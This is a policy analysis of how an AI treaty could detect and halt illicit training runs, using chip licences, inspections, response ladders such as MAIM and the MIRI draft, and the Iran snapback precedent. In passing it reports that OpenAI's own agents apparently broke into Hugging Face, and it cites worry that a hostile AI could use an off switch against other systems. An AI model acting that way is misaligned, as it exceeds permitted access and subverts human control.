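A wrongful halt is expensive but affordable. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 would cost about $3.1 billion. If the chips last four years, leaving them idle wastes about $2.1 million a day, or $30 million over two weeks. Customers who rely on the site could lose more. Disconnecting only the fast links between groups of chips might avoid much of that loss, because the site could still serve customers.

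Losing a lead may matter more to governments than the financial cost. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. By that estimate, mistakenly halting all leading American projects for one month would use up about a sixth of the lead. This concern applies mainly to a looser agreement that still lets countries compete, since the MIRI draft would ban such projects altogether.

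A rival could exploit this by inventing suspicions. Even if the accuser had to pay $30 million in compensation, that would be a small price for delaying a competitor by two weeks. According to Tom's Hardware, China has already raised a similar concern, suggesting that an agreed slowdown of AI could be used to hold back its industry.

A mutual halt removes most of this incentive, because the accuser has to stop comparable clusters of its own. It also implies less guilt, since both sides stop. Other countries could use the time to catch up, but Scher and colleagues think the next closest would need a couple of years, so the United States and China would lose little of their joint lead in a halt of a few weeks.

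Matching halts, in which the accuser stops its own AI chips too, would not deter every false accuser. A country with few chips would lose little by demanding one, and a country with a hidden cluster would gain while everyone else stopped. A treaty could limit the damage by capping halts at, say, two 14-day periods per site each year unless inspectors found new evidence. An innocent site would then be idle for at most 8% of the year.

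In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) leave open whether a wider pause should begin in the United States, elsewhere or everywhere at once. They suggest that a country with a long lead could stop first to gain time for talks and show that it takes the danger seriously. A government that expected its rival to keep working would probably refuse to stop first.

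### Suspending chip deliveries

Governments can stop deliveries quickly once they decide to. On 16 November 2026 the US government announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The rule took effect three days later, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Bessent had complained the week before that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict certain chips, so it seems to have taken the government much longer to decide on the rule than to put it into effect.

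A supply cut does not affect equipment that has already arrived, as the Cuban quarantine showed, and smugglers can evade it. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the United States arrested a man accused of sending China servers containing more than $300 million worth of AI chips, using papers for Malaysia and Singapore.

Deliveries may also stop to third countries, even those that have done nothing wrong. After a smuggling case in March 2026, two US senators wanted to suspend licences for China and for intermediaries in South-east Asia, according to *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* (Tom's Hardware).

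A suspension can also do lasting damage to trade. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because they were trying to develop their own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Buyers who expect sudden cut-offs have good reason to find other suppliers and may not return. China also threatened countermeasures over the November rule.

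The United States may already have lost much of its ability to suspend chip deliveries to China, because it can't suspend deliveries that have ended. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, the most advanced chips it could ship there. If an AI treaty restored some of this trade under monitoring, its members could suspend it when they suspected a violation.

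### Disabling chips remotely

Remote control of the chips could stop a run even if the owner objects. In one design, each chip needs a digitally signed licence and stops working when the licence expires. The issuer can halt a cluster by refusing to renew its licences.

The response time depends on how long each licence lasts. With 30-day licences issued at different times, refusing to renew them would take 15 days on average to stop a chip, and 30 at worst. This is too slow to stop a three-day run. A daily licence would be fast enough, but a fault at the issuer could then shut down every innocent data centre within a day.

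Licences could instead limit the amount of computation. If 10,000 chips each had a licence for 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, together they could perform half the computation that the MIRI draft allows in one run. Chips running at full capacity would need new licences after about a day and a half. Chips that serve customers would also use up their allowance, so inspectors would have to check what the chips had been used for before renewing their licences.

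Technology for locating chips is much closer to use than technology for disabling them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that researchers have demonstrated on H100s. A server in a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. The delay gives the chip's maximum distance from the server. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds, round trip, is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A cheat can slow the reply down but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. However, a cheat might extract the chip's secret identity code and let a device elsewhere answer for it.

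Nvidia announced at the end of November that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to track their chips this way or with similar tools, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The proposed Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track advanced processors and report suspected diversion. Eastland reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law.

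The act would not allow anyone to switch a chip off. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports it, plans to propose a law next year requiring advanced chips to check for a valid licence before they connect, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Even if that law passed, older chips without the mechanism would remain in use, and Chinese manufacturers would not have to comply.

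Barnett and Scher call for a much broader "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions that would let a legitimate authority halt dangerous AI work throughout the world. It could have several levels, with halts of different lengths for different activities. A short halt at one suspected site might be the lowest level. They want countries to enforce it collectively but have not settled who should control it. They also list the acceptable rate of false alarms as an open question.

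The MIRI draft treaty mentions mutual disabling mechanisms, which would let parties shut down one another's chips. These could reassure two rivals that neither could continue a forbidden run. But if a country's hospitals, power grid or armed forces depended on those chips, its rival could use the mechanism to begin an attack. Hackers might steal the shutdown codes, and Barnett and Scher raise the possibility that a hostile AI system could use an off switch against other AI systems.

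Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any use of a tool that can disable chips. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder of a secret key has a 5% chance each year of losing it to an attacker, independently of the others. If either of two governments can disable the chips alone, the attacker has about a 10% annual chance of gaining control. Requiring both keys reduces this to 0.25%, but the accused government could then block a halt by withholding its key. If any three of five keys are enough, the risk is about 0.12% and no single holder can block a halt.

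A built-in delay would also make a surprise attack less useful. If the chips gave a day's public warning before stopping, their owner could protect essential services and protest. A day's delay would hardly matter in a 146-day run, but a run on 100,000 chips that needed only seven hours to cross the limit would do so before the chips stopped. Governments would probably insist on exempting military chips, which could then be used to hide a violation.

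### Court orders before a verdict

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, can already order "provisional measures" under Article 41 of its statute to protect either side's rights until it decides the case.

The Court can order measures before the applicant has proved its whole case. The applicant must show that the Court appears to have jurisdiction, that the rights it claims are plausible, and that the requested measures would protect those rights. There must also be a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm before the final judgment. The Court says in its orders that they do not prejudge the outcome. In 2001 it ruled that these orders are legally binding.

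The table gives six well-known examples, which are not a representative sample.

| Case | Days from request to order | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| French nuclear tests, 1973 (Australia's case) | 44 | France continued testing |
| US hostages in Tehran, 1979 | 16 | Iran held the hostages until January 1981 |
| LaGrand, a German prisoner in the United States, 1999 | 1 | Arizona executed him the same day |
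| Temple border dispute between Cambodia and Thailand, 2011 | 81 | Both withdrew troops a year later |
| Jadhav, an Indian prisoner in Pakistan, 2017 | 10 | Pakistan did not execute him |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | 18 | Russia continued the war |

The Court can act within a day, but it cannot itself force a state to obey. The French case is the closest parallel to an AI halt, because it concerned a weapons programme that the government considered vital. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and did not appear. Members of an AI treaty would need to accept a court's authority in advance, and a determined violator might still ignore its orders.

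The Court's approach still shows how to write an order that implies no guilt. In October 2008, after the war between Georgia and Russia, it ordered both countries to refrain from racial discrimination in the disputed areas. In April 2011 it decided that it had no jurisdiction over the case. The order had by then lasted almost two and a half years, but it did little harm because it applied to both sides and demanded nothing that an innocent country would mind. An order to shut down data centres for that long would be far more costly.

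### Iran's suspension and the problem of ending a halt

Iran accepted an interim measure while the IAEA investigated its secret nuclear work. On 21 October 2003 it promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend uranium enrichment and allow stricter inspections. The suspension began 20 days later, on 10 November. Iran described it as voluntary, and a second agreement in November 2004 stated that it was not a legal obligation. Iran could therefore suspend enrichment without admitting that its programme was illegal.

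The two sides soon disagreed about what Iran had agreed to stop. Iran kept making and assembling centrifuge parts, and didn't promise to stop until February 2004. That summer it announced it would start again. The November agreement was more specific, and also covered the conversion of uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. An AI halt would need a similar list, because a developer told only to stop training could still install more chips, improve its algorithms or produce training data.

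Iran also used the time to prepare. Its chief negotiator, Hassan Rouhani, later said the country had finished a conversion plant at Isfahan while the talks kept the situation calm. Iran restarted conversion in August 2005 after the European countries asked it to give up enrichment for the long term. In January 2006 it broke the IAEA's seals at Natanz and resumed enrichment work there.

The suspension nevertheless kept the centrifuges at Natanz from enriching uranium for about 26 months, and inspectors learned a great deal in that time. It did not produce a lasting settlement. Since the evidence suggested real violations, the suspension was probably worthwhile, but the Europeans had no agreed plan for what to do if the talks failed.

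Iran's refusal to make the suspension permanent illustrates a common objection to interim halts, which is that the country asking for one has little reason to end it, because some doubt always remains. Barnett and Scher hope that a short pause will lead to a moratorium lasting years or decades, which would give an accused state more reason to worry. Innocent governments may refuse to stop even for a week if they expect an investigation to become a ban.

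It would help if the halt expired after a fixed period, such as 14 days, unless inspectors reported new evidence or the accused state had blocked their work. A guilty state might wait out the 14 days, so inspectors would need access from the first day and permission to keep monitoring the site after the chips restart. If they still could not tell whether the run was legal, the treaty members would have to choose between extending the halt, which might punish an innocent state, and letting the run restart, which might allow a violator to finish it.

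## What response ladders have been proposed for AI, and would they act in time?

If the accused refuses a halt, or inspectors still cannot tell whether its run is legal, the other governments need a next step, which they can agree on in advance as part of a response ladder. Researchers have drafted several for AI. One relies on rivals threatening each other with sabotage and needs no treaty. Another is part of MIRI's draft agreement. A third would put most advanced AI chips under an international body that could cut violators off. None of the three appears to be any government's official policy.

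### From espionage to open conflict

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that states would sabotage any rival's attempt to gain dominance through AI, and that the fear of sabotage should discourage such attempts. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The table gives their example of a ladder.

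| Rung | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones, spying on their buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, quietly spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Attacking the systems of a data centre or its power plant, deleting code |
| Physical strike | Bombing a data centre or its power plant |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres at once, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

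Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes would probably be unnecessary. They urge states to improve their cyberweapons so that they can stop an AI project without bombing it, and to build large data centres far from cities in case someone does bomb one.

The ladder has no deadlines and no standard of proof. Under the proposal, a state can expect an attack if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk. In practice, the most nervous rival able to attack would decide how much evidence is enough.

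The lower rungs could be very fast or very slow, depending on what a government had done before it suspected a violation. An intelligence agency that already had access to a developer's network might sabotage a training run within hours. One that started from nothing might need years, as the makers of Stuxnet apparently did. A government that had not prepared might have no quick option except a strike.

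Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to make the rungs clear to each other, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. This is hard to reconcile with covert sabotage, which works best when the owner blames a software bug. The first hostile act the owner recognises might then be an open cyberattack or a missile strike.

A government could also use the threat of sabotage to press for milder steps, such as an inspection. It would then not have to rely on spies alone to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves customers.

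### From a question to Protective Actions

Articles X to XII of the MIRI draft set out the steps below, starting with a letter. The Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, would at first consist only of the United States and China.

| Step | Who takes it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of concern | Any party | None |
| Acknowledgement | The accused | 36 hours |
| Clarification | The accused | 5 days |
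| Call for a challenge inspection | The Council | None |
| Access to the site | The accused | 24 hours after the call |
| Finding of a violation | The Council | None |
| Extra monitoring, limits on AI work, surrender of chips or a call for sanctions | The Council | None |
| Protective Actions (sabotage, seizure or force) | Any party | None |

Scher and colleagues took much of this from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but cut its limit for an explanation from ten days to five, and think even that may be too long. They also cut the time a host can keep inspectors out of a site, from 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to 24 hours after the Council's call.

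During those 24 hours, officials from another party may watch the site and search the people and vehicles that leave it. This makes carrying a model out on a storage drive harder than it would be under the chemical weapons rules, but the developer could still send a copy over a network cable.

Other parts of the procedure could slow an inspection. Both the accused and the accuser must approve the inspectors, which could take days unless the technical body already has an agreed list. The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, or about one every 18 days, unless the Council changes the limit. A government with something to hide could build a few suspicious but legal facilities so that its rivals use up their inspections on them.

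### Off-switches held by many states

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a more recent proposal, builds on MAIM. An international organisation would gather most of the computing power used for advanced AI into a few secure sites and supervise the work there. Member states could then use the resulting models for approved purposes.

This organisation would also have a response ladder. For a minor violation, it would restrict a state's access to the most advanced models. For a more serious one, it would cut off access to all advanced models, and for the most serious, it would reduce the state's access to computing power in general. Harsher penalties would need more votes.

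Member states could also act without the organisation. A minority of them, perhaps 30%, could together switch off the chips used for a dangerous project. In extreme cases, a single state could attack a site with missiles, which is one reason to build the sites in remote places. The proposal keeps this option outside the organisation's control so that states could still act if someone had captured the organisation.

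The low voting threshold makes it hard for a few allies of a violator to protect it. With 50 members, 15 votes would be enough to shut down a project. But 15 governments that trusted the same faulty intelligence could shut down an innocent one.

Off-switches would probably be the fastest of these measures once members had voted to use them. But members might have to go straight from penalties to sabotage or missiles against a hidden site whose chips lacked off-switches. The proposal also assumes that the United States and China would give up direct control of most of their best chips, a far larger concession than accepting inspectors.

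The table compares the three ladders.

| | MAIM | MIRI draft | Multi-Sovereign strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Any state with the means | The Council for inspections and penalties; any party for Protective Actions | The organisation, a large minority of members, or one state in extreme cases |
| Evidence required | A rival's belief that the risk is unacceptable | "Credible information" to inspect, "credible evidence" for Protective Actions | Enough votes; no stated probability |
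| Deadlines | None | Three for the accused, none for the Council | None |
| Reversibility | Low once sabotage begins | High until someone destroys chips or a site | High for lost access and off-switches, none for strikes |
| Limits on force | Cyberattacks preferred to strikes | Last resort, necessary, proportionate and only against superintelligence projects; review afterwards | Last resort, at remote sites |

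MIRI's proposal is the only one of the three that sets a deadline for an accused government to answer. It also has the most detailed limits on force, including bans on annexation and regime change.

### Could the MIRI procedure finish before the run does?

If the accused takes all the time the draft allows, its clarification arrives on day 5. If the Council then calls for an inspection at once, inspectors can enter on day 6. Each day the Council spends deliberating delays entry by a day. The table applies this schedule to two of the earlier examples, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 H100s and one of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000.

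| Milestone | Days after notice | 2.9-day run, notice on the first day | 146-day run, notice on day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement due | 1.5 | 1.4 days left | About 84 days left |
| Clarification due | 5 | Finished 2.1 days earlier | 81 days left |
| Earliest access | 6 | Finished 3.1 days earlier | 80 days left |

The short run ends before the accused has to explain itself, even though the example generously assumes that analysts noticed the run as it began. Article X also lets a party request an inspection directly, so an accuser could skip the letters. If the Council agreed within an hour or two, inspectors could be inside in little more than a day. They would then have less than two days to find the run and get someone to stop it.

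The limit has a safety margin, so missing that deadline would not necessarily be a disaster. A late inspection could still find the chips before the owner used them for something larger.

The procedure does much better against the long run. Suppose the Council deliberates for three days before it calls the inspection. The inspection and preliminary report then take the full six and a half days that the chemical weapons rules allow, and the Council needs another week to reach a finding. The finding would come on about day 82, with 63 days left. That is enough time for sabotage, or for a month of sanctions followed by sabotage, but sanctions alone would probably be too slow.

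This margin would shrink quickly if algorithms kept improving at the historical rate. A year later, a run could achieve the same result in 49 days. If analysts again noticed it about two-fifths of the way through, the Council would reach its finding six days before the run ended. A year after that, the run would end before inspectors had written their report.

Scher and colleagues hope that a timetable of hours and days is fast enough for parties to wait for a ruling before they take Protective Actions. This is reasonable for very large runs, but it depends mostly on the Council, which has no deadlines and must agree by consensus even to order an inspection. In the arms control disputes described earlier, deciding took much longer than learning the facts. Giving the Council a deadline would speed up the process more than cutting the accused's five days to three.

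Shorter reply deadlines could also hurt innocent governments. Even five days would not have been enough for OpenAI to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, so a government answering for a company might have to send an incomplete reply.

### A missing rung

The draft has no provision for a temporary halt at a suspected site during the exchange of letters. The technical body can pause a run it already monitors, but under Article XI the Council imposes restrictions or even extra monitoring only after it has found a violation.

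In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) suggested a more flexible approach, in which other countries could step up inspections when they had only a little evidence against a state. His example was the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran accepted much closer monitoring.

A halt would fit easily into the published text. Article VII already requires owners to switch off any AI hardware that the technical body cannot verify, and to keep it off under observation. The drafters could extend this rule to suspected sites and make the halt due with the acknowledgement, 36 hours after the notice. In the 146-day example, the Council would then reach its finding with about 84 days of the run left, instead of 63. A 2.9-day run would stop about halfway through if the notice came on the first day.

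A guilty government might refuse, and the Council could then treat the refusal itself as a violation, much as the IAEA's board did with North Korea.

### The emergency exception

Under Article XII, a party should try milder measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before it uses force, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations".

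Some exception is necessary, because none of those measures could stop a run that ends on Thursday. A cheat who knew that its rivals had to try all of them first would also have weeks of guaranteed safety.

The draft does not define an emergency, and the state that wants to use force decides whether there is one. The first paragraph of the same article justifies early action by the speed of the threat, so a government could argue that every suspected superintelligence project is time-sensitive and skip the milder measures.

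An honest government could also reach this conclusion, because it would seldom know how much time was left. Suppose analysts are sure that a 146-day run is under way but don't know when it started, so every stage is equally likely. The chance that it will end within the roughly 22 days the full procedure takes is then about 15%. Some leaders would accept that risk, while others would call it an emergency and strike.

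Haste might also lead to action on weaker evidence, although a late strike needs stronger evidence than an early one. The draft's wording does little to prevent this, because it permits action on credible evidence that a state "imminently intends" to break the rules. Intent is much harder to prove than the existence of a running data centre.

The drafters could narrow the exception by requiring a government to send the Council a written estimate of the time left and to show that the next milder step would take longer than that. The estimate might be wrong, but other members could check it afterwards, and a government that had to put its reasoning in writing would find it harder to invent an emergency.

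### The promise not to retaliate

Under Article XII, parties also make an unusual promise not to regard another party's "measured" Protective Actions as provocative, and not to answer them with reprisals or sanctions. The state that acts must publish a statement naming its targets, its purpose and the conditions under which it will stop.

The promise would give the target's allies a reason to stay out of the conflict, since they had agreed to the rule themselves. The target's leaders could tell their public that the treaty obliged them to hold back. They might also be less afraid that the attack was the start of an invasion, knowing it would end once inspectors had confirmed a halt.

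But the promise covers only actions that meet the article's requirements, and the target would probably deny that the action against it did. An innocent government would say the evidence was not credible, while a guilty one has already broken the treaty and may not feel bound by this part either. The promise also does not bind countries that never joined, although the article permits attacks on them too.

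Article XII would also require a state to announce its action publicly, either at once or "as soon as security permits". This would rule out the silence that probably made it easier for Syria not to retaliate in 2007. A state that kept its sabotage secret could not claim the article's protection.

The statement might also arrive too late. In the first hours of a cyberattack on its data centres, a nuclear-armed state would have to guess whether the attack would spread to its military networks.

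Together, the exception and the promise could make force too easy to use. A government could declare an emergency, skip the milder steps and expect the target not to hit back. It would then have little reason to check its evidence carefully, as was the case for the United States when it attacked the Al-Shifa factory. The Council can review a Protective Action and penalise a party that acted wrongly, but only after the damage is done. It is also unclear how the Council could do so if the attacker were one of its two founding members.

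*Article XII* from If Anyone Builds It is a similar text that involves more outsiders. An international agency, rather than the coalition, can certify that the dangerous work has stopped. The Council must also report its review to a conference of all the parties, which would make the review harder to suppress. In both versions, however, the attacker can also end the action on its own judgement, and neither version lets anyone block an attack in advance.

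### Should a ladder be public?

Scher and colleagues note that similar agreements usually leave the possible use of force unstated. They spell it out because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows what will follow a violation. Doing so also let them set limits on force, such as requiring that civilian harm from air strikes be minimised.

A public ladder should also cause fewer misunderstandings. If two governments have agreed that a cyberattack on a cooling system is a response to a suspected training run, the victim has less reason to mistake it for preparation for war.

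The main argument against publishing a response ladder is that a cheat can plan around it. Under the MIRI timetable, the owner of 10,000 hidden H100s could answer each letter at the last moment and complete two runs of 10²⁴ FLOP before inspectors had the right to enter. A cheat could also repeatedly commit only violations that were likely to bring sanctions but not force.

A published threat can also constrain the state that makes it, because if a rival crosses the stated line, the state must either attack or lose credibility. The Multi-Sovereign strategy would avoid this by announcing the rungs early but keeping the thresholds vague, so that leaders could respond to the circumstances. Its author is unsure whether this kind of pressure would do more good than harm.

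Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security company Gladstone AI, wants the United States to have enforcement tools ready for a future deal. When the podcast host Liron Shapira asked whether those tools should include bombing rogue data centres, Harris did not answer directly, saying that "certain things don't have to be said."

Vagueness is also dangerous, because a government may cross a line it did not know was there. A sensible compromise would be to publish the limits on force and whatever an accused government needs to stop the process, such as how to request an inspection and which records to keep. States could keep secret how long they would wait before using force. A cheating government would then know how to back down but could not count on a fixed number of safe days.

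### Is a treaty attainable at all?

Many people who follow relations between the United States and China think this discussion is premature. Harris calls a treaty a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it and nobody yet has the technology to confirm that China has stopped. He expects an agreement between the two presidents only after an AI disaster that kills many people. Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* quotes Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai, who took a milder view and thought concrete joint steps might need "some accident or crisis".

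Others would object to a treaty even if one could be reached. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They say American courts would make American companies obey the rules, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not, much as Germany evaded the Treaty of Versailles. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, similarly said, "We don't have trust and we can't verify," according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

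The argument about cheating is most convincing where violations are hard to detect. Scher concedes that small data centres would be hard to find and a ban on AI research hard to verify. The argument is much less convincing for the largest data centres, which use as much electricity as a town. A government that expected its rival to cheat would also have more reason to want inspectors there, provided it could act on what they found.

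Hendrycks and colleagues share some of these doubts. They think states would break a treaty without a threat of force behind it, and they present MAIM as a situation that already exists without a treaty. Scher and colleagues agree that force has to be available, and accept that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist. The two groups differ mainly over whether rules and inspections should come before sabotage.

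Some of the lower rungs would not need a treaty. MIRI's summary suggests a gradual path: the United States and China would first make joint public commitments, then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs in advance. Limits and inspections would come later. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* also expects a layered arrangement to emerge over at least a year or two, rather than a single arms control treaty.

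Even some opponents of a treaty would accept the first of these steps. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* warns American negotiators against binding commitments and verifiable targets, but supports regular talks and praises the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The United States and China could therefore adopt the 36-hour acknowledgement as a voluntary rule for their new incident channel.

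It may be unclear who in the Chinese or American government should answer a notice of concern. According to the Asia Society, at least eight Chinese ministries, agencies and other bodies have a stake in AI safety, but none has clear authority to assess the risks of the most advanced models. The American system for evaluating such models is voluntary and incomplete, and several agencies are competing to lead it. An official who received a notice might therefore spend much of the 36 hours finding out who was responsible for replying.

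## Who should decide, and can the decision be made in advance?

Once the accused government has answered a notice of concern, somebody has to judge the answer and choose a response. This was the slowest stage in past arms control disputes. An AI treaty could leave the choice to all its members, most of them, a technical body or any single state. It could also fix the response in advance, so that a particular event triggers it automatically.

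The table compares these options using invented accuracy figures and rough guesses about speed. Five governments judge the evidence separately, and each would vote to act against 10% of innocent parties and 80% of violators. The technical body is as accurate as a single government. The automatic trigger uses the test from the earlier example, which flags 5% of innocent parties and 90% of violators.

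| Who decides | Likely speed | Acts against an innocent party | Acts against a real violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | Hours to weeks | 41% | Almost 100% |
| Three of the five | Days to weeks | 0.9% | 94% |
| All five | Weeks, or never | 0.001% | 33% |
| A technical body | Hours to days | 10% | 80% |
| An automatic trigger | Minutes to a day | 5% | 90% |

Letting any state act alone catches nearly every violator, but it harms about two in five innocent parties. Requiring consensus almost never harms an innocent party, but it misses two-thirds of violators, and all of them if the violator has a vote. A majority vote does well at both catching violators and sparing innocent parties, but only if the governments judge separately and don't all rely on the same informant.

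### The accused member's veto

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China, the two founding members of the Executive Council, could each block a challenge inspection of its own sites. Article III requires consensus for all the Council's "proactive" decisions, and the draft makes no exception when a member is the accused. The accuser could still impose its own sanctions or take Protective Actions, but it would have no joint procedure for finding out whether its accusation was right.

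Article III does let the technical body take some actions first and face a veto later. The body can order a pause in a monitored training run, and an accused member that objected would have to veto the order, which is more conspicuous than withholding consent. The head of the technical body can also tighten the limits on training runs, chip clusters and research immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but these changes lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them. The Council may delegate further powers, perhaps including inspections, but each member keeps its veto over how the body uses them. None of these powers would get inspectors into an undeclared site in a Council member's territory against that member's wishes.

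On a council of two, barring the accused from voting would leave the accuser to decide alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars both sides, which works because its council has many other members, but here that would leave nobody to vote. The draft allows the Council to grow, although Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that the agreement can adapt quickly.

The consensus rule is defensible because neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to join a body that could send inspectors to its military sites over its objections. The rule also protects both from false accusations. It should cause much less trouble when the suspect is a third country, unless that country is a close ally of one of the two. The draft also requires the technical body to give both governments all its information unfiltered, so the accuser would still have access to monitoring data after a veto.

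Vetoing an inspection would also be evidence of a violation. Suppose one alarm has flagged a site, and the chance of a violation is 27%. If guilty governments would refuse an inspection 90% of the time and innocent ones 20% of the time, a refusal raises that chance to 62%, which is above the 55% at which a strike became better than doing nothing in the earlier example. A veto could therefore push the accuser towards force just after closing off the milder option. If innocent governments often refused to protect military secrets, say 60% of the time, a refusal would raise the chance only to 36%. Refusals are therefore harder to interpret under a treaty that makes them a normal right.

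### How the Iran deal got around the veto

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal had a similar problem. The deal lifted UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear work. If Iran cheated, Russia or China could have vetoed the sanctions' return. A clause called "snapback" solved this by reversing the vote. The table shows the steps.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| A joint commission of the parties tries to settle the complaint | 15 days |
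| Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both consider it | 15 days |
| The commission considers the board's opinion | 5 days |
| The accuser notifies the UN Security Council of "significant non-performance", and the Council can vote to keep the sanctions lifted | 30 days |

The whole process takes about 65 days, unless the parties agree to extend the first two steps. If the Council does not adopt a resolution within the last 30 days, the old sanctions return automatically, as the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions* explains. Iran's allies on the Council can't veto their return, as they could veto new sanctions, because it doesn't require a vote. But an accuser that is a permanent member can veto the resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted.

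Britain, France and Germany activated the dispute process on 14 January 2020 (United Nations, 2025) and notified the Security Council on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the nine votes it needed, so it failed without a veto (the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A second attempt failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

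Snapback took 30 days once the three governments asked for it, whereas the Council had needed 15 months to impose its first sanctions on Iran after the IAEA's finding in 2005. But the governments asked more than five and a half years after they began the dispute process, and only 51 days before the clause was due to expire.

### What has snapback achieved?

Russia and China say the sanctions never legally returned. According to Security Council Report (2025), which follows the Council's work, they and Iran argued that the three European countries' notification was "null and void" because those countries had broken their own commitments under the deal and skipped parts of the dispute process. Britain replied that the clause requires only a notification from a party that believes there has been significant non-performance.

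Countries had already argued about who could use the clause. The United States left the deal in 2018 but claimed in a letter to the United Nations (2020) that it still had a "fixed right" to restore the sanctions. Its attempt failed, and Iran's Foreign Ministry cites that failure as a precedent against the Europeans. The British reading fits the wording of the clause better, but the disagreement continues. An AI treaty with a snapback should specify whether a party that has left the treaty or broken its rules can still use the snapback.

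The restored sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals with Iran and penalise work on its ballistic missiles, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026). They also prohibit uranium enrichment. But the UN can barely monitor these measures. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the sanctions committee still had no chair in September 2026 and could not work. Russia and China had rejected all eight candidates for its panel of experts, and on 17 September they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate.

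Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every UN member (UK Foreign Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*). But the United States says Russia sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025 (The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). The United States now wants a monitoring panel outside the UN.

Snapback has not restored the inspectors' access either. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that Iran responded by announcing it would suspend its new agreement with the IAEA. Sanctions may have put some pressure on Iran, but their effect is very hard to separate from that of the June 2025 strikes and the 2026 war.

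The clause restored the legal prohibitions despite Russian and Chinese opposition, which was all its designers could guarantee. Every later step that needed the Council's agreement was another chance to block enforcement. An AI treaty with a similar clause would need inspectors who have been appointed, funded and given standing permission to enter before anyone suspects a violation.

### A halt that starts when inspectors are refused entry

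The MIRI draft could use the same reversal for inspections. An inspection would go ahead on request unless the Council voted to stop it, and under the consensus rule the accuser could always block that vote. The draft's limit of 20 inspections a year in each country would then be the main protection against harassment.

The treaty could also specify in advance what happens if the host refuses inspection. Suppose inspectors arrive at a suspected site and the host has 24 hours to admit them. If they are still outside after that, the host must switch off the chips and let observers confirm that the building is cooling down. The halt lasts at most 14 days and ends sooner if inspectors get in and find nothing wrong.

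Refusing entry to inspectors is a clearer trigger than power readings or satellite images, because it is much easier to establish whether inspectors got in than what the chips were computing. A host could still have an innocent reason for keeping them out, such as a fire, so the rule would need a short list of exceptions and an alternative to immediate entry, such as sealing the power supply until the inspectors can enter.

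The automatic halt would be much faster than a Council decision. If the inspectors arrived on the day of the first alarm, the halt would be due one day later. Under the earlier assumptions, the MIRI procedure took about 22 days to reach a finding. If a run needed 2.9 days on 10,000 H100s and the alarm came at the start, the automatic halt would stop it with almost two days of computation left.

A response decided in advance would also be more credible. Without one, a government planning to cheat may expect its rivals to argue, or to ignore the violation because of an election or a trade deal. In the earlier deterrence formula, with a 90% chance of detection, raising the chance of a response from 20% to 90% cuts the penalty needed to deter cheating from 4.6 times the gain to about a quarter of the gain. Officials would also face less pressure to make an exception, and the accused government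 would have less reason to treat a halt as an insult if the same rule applied to everyone.

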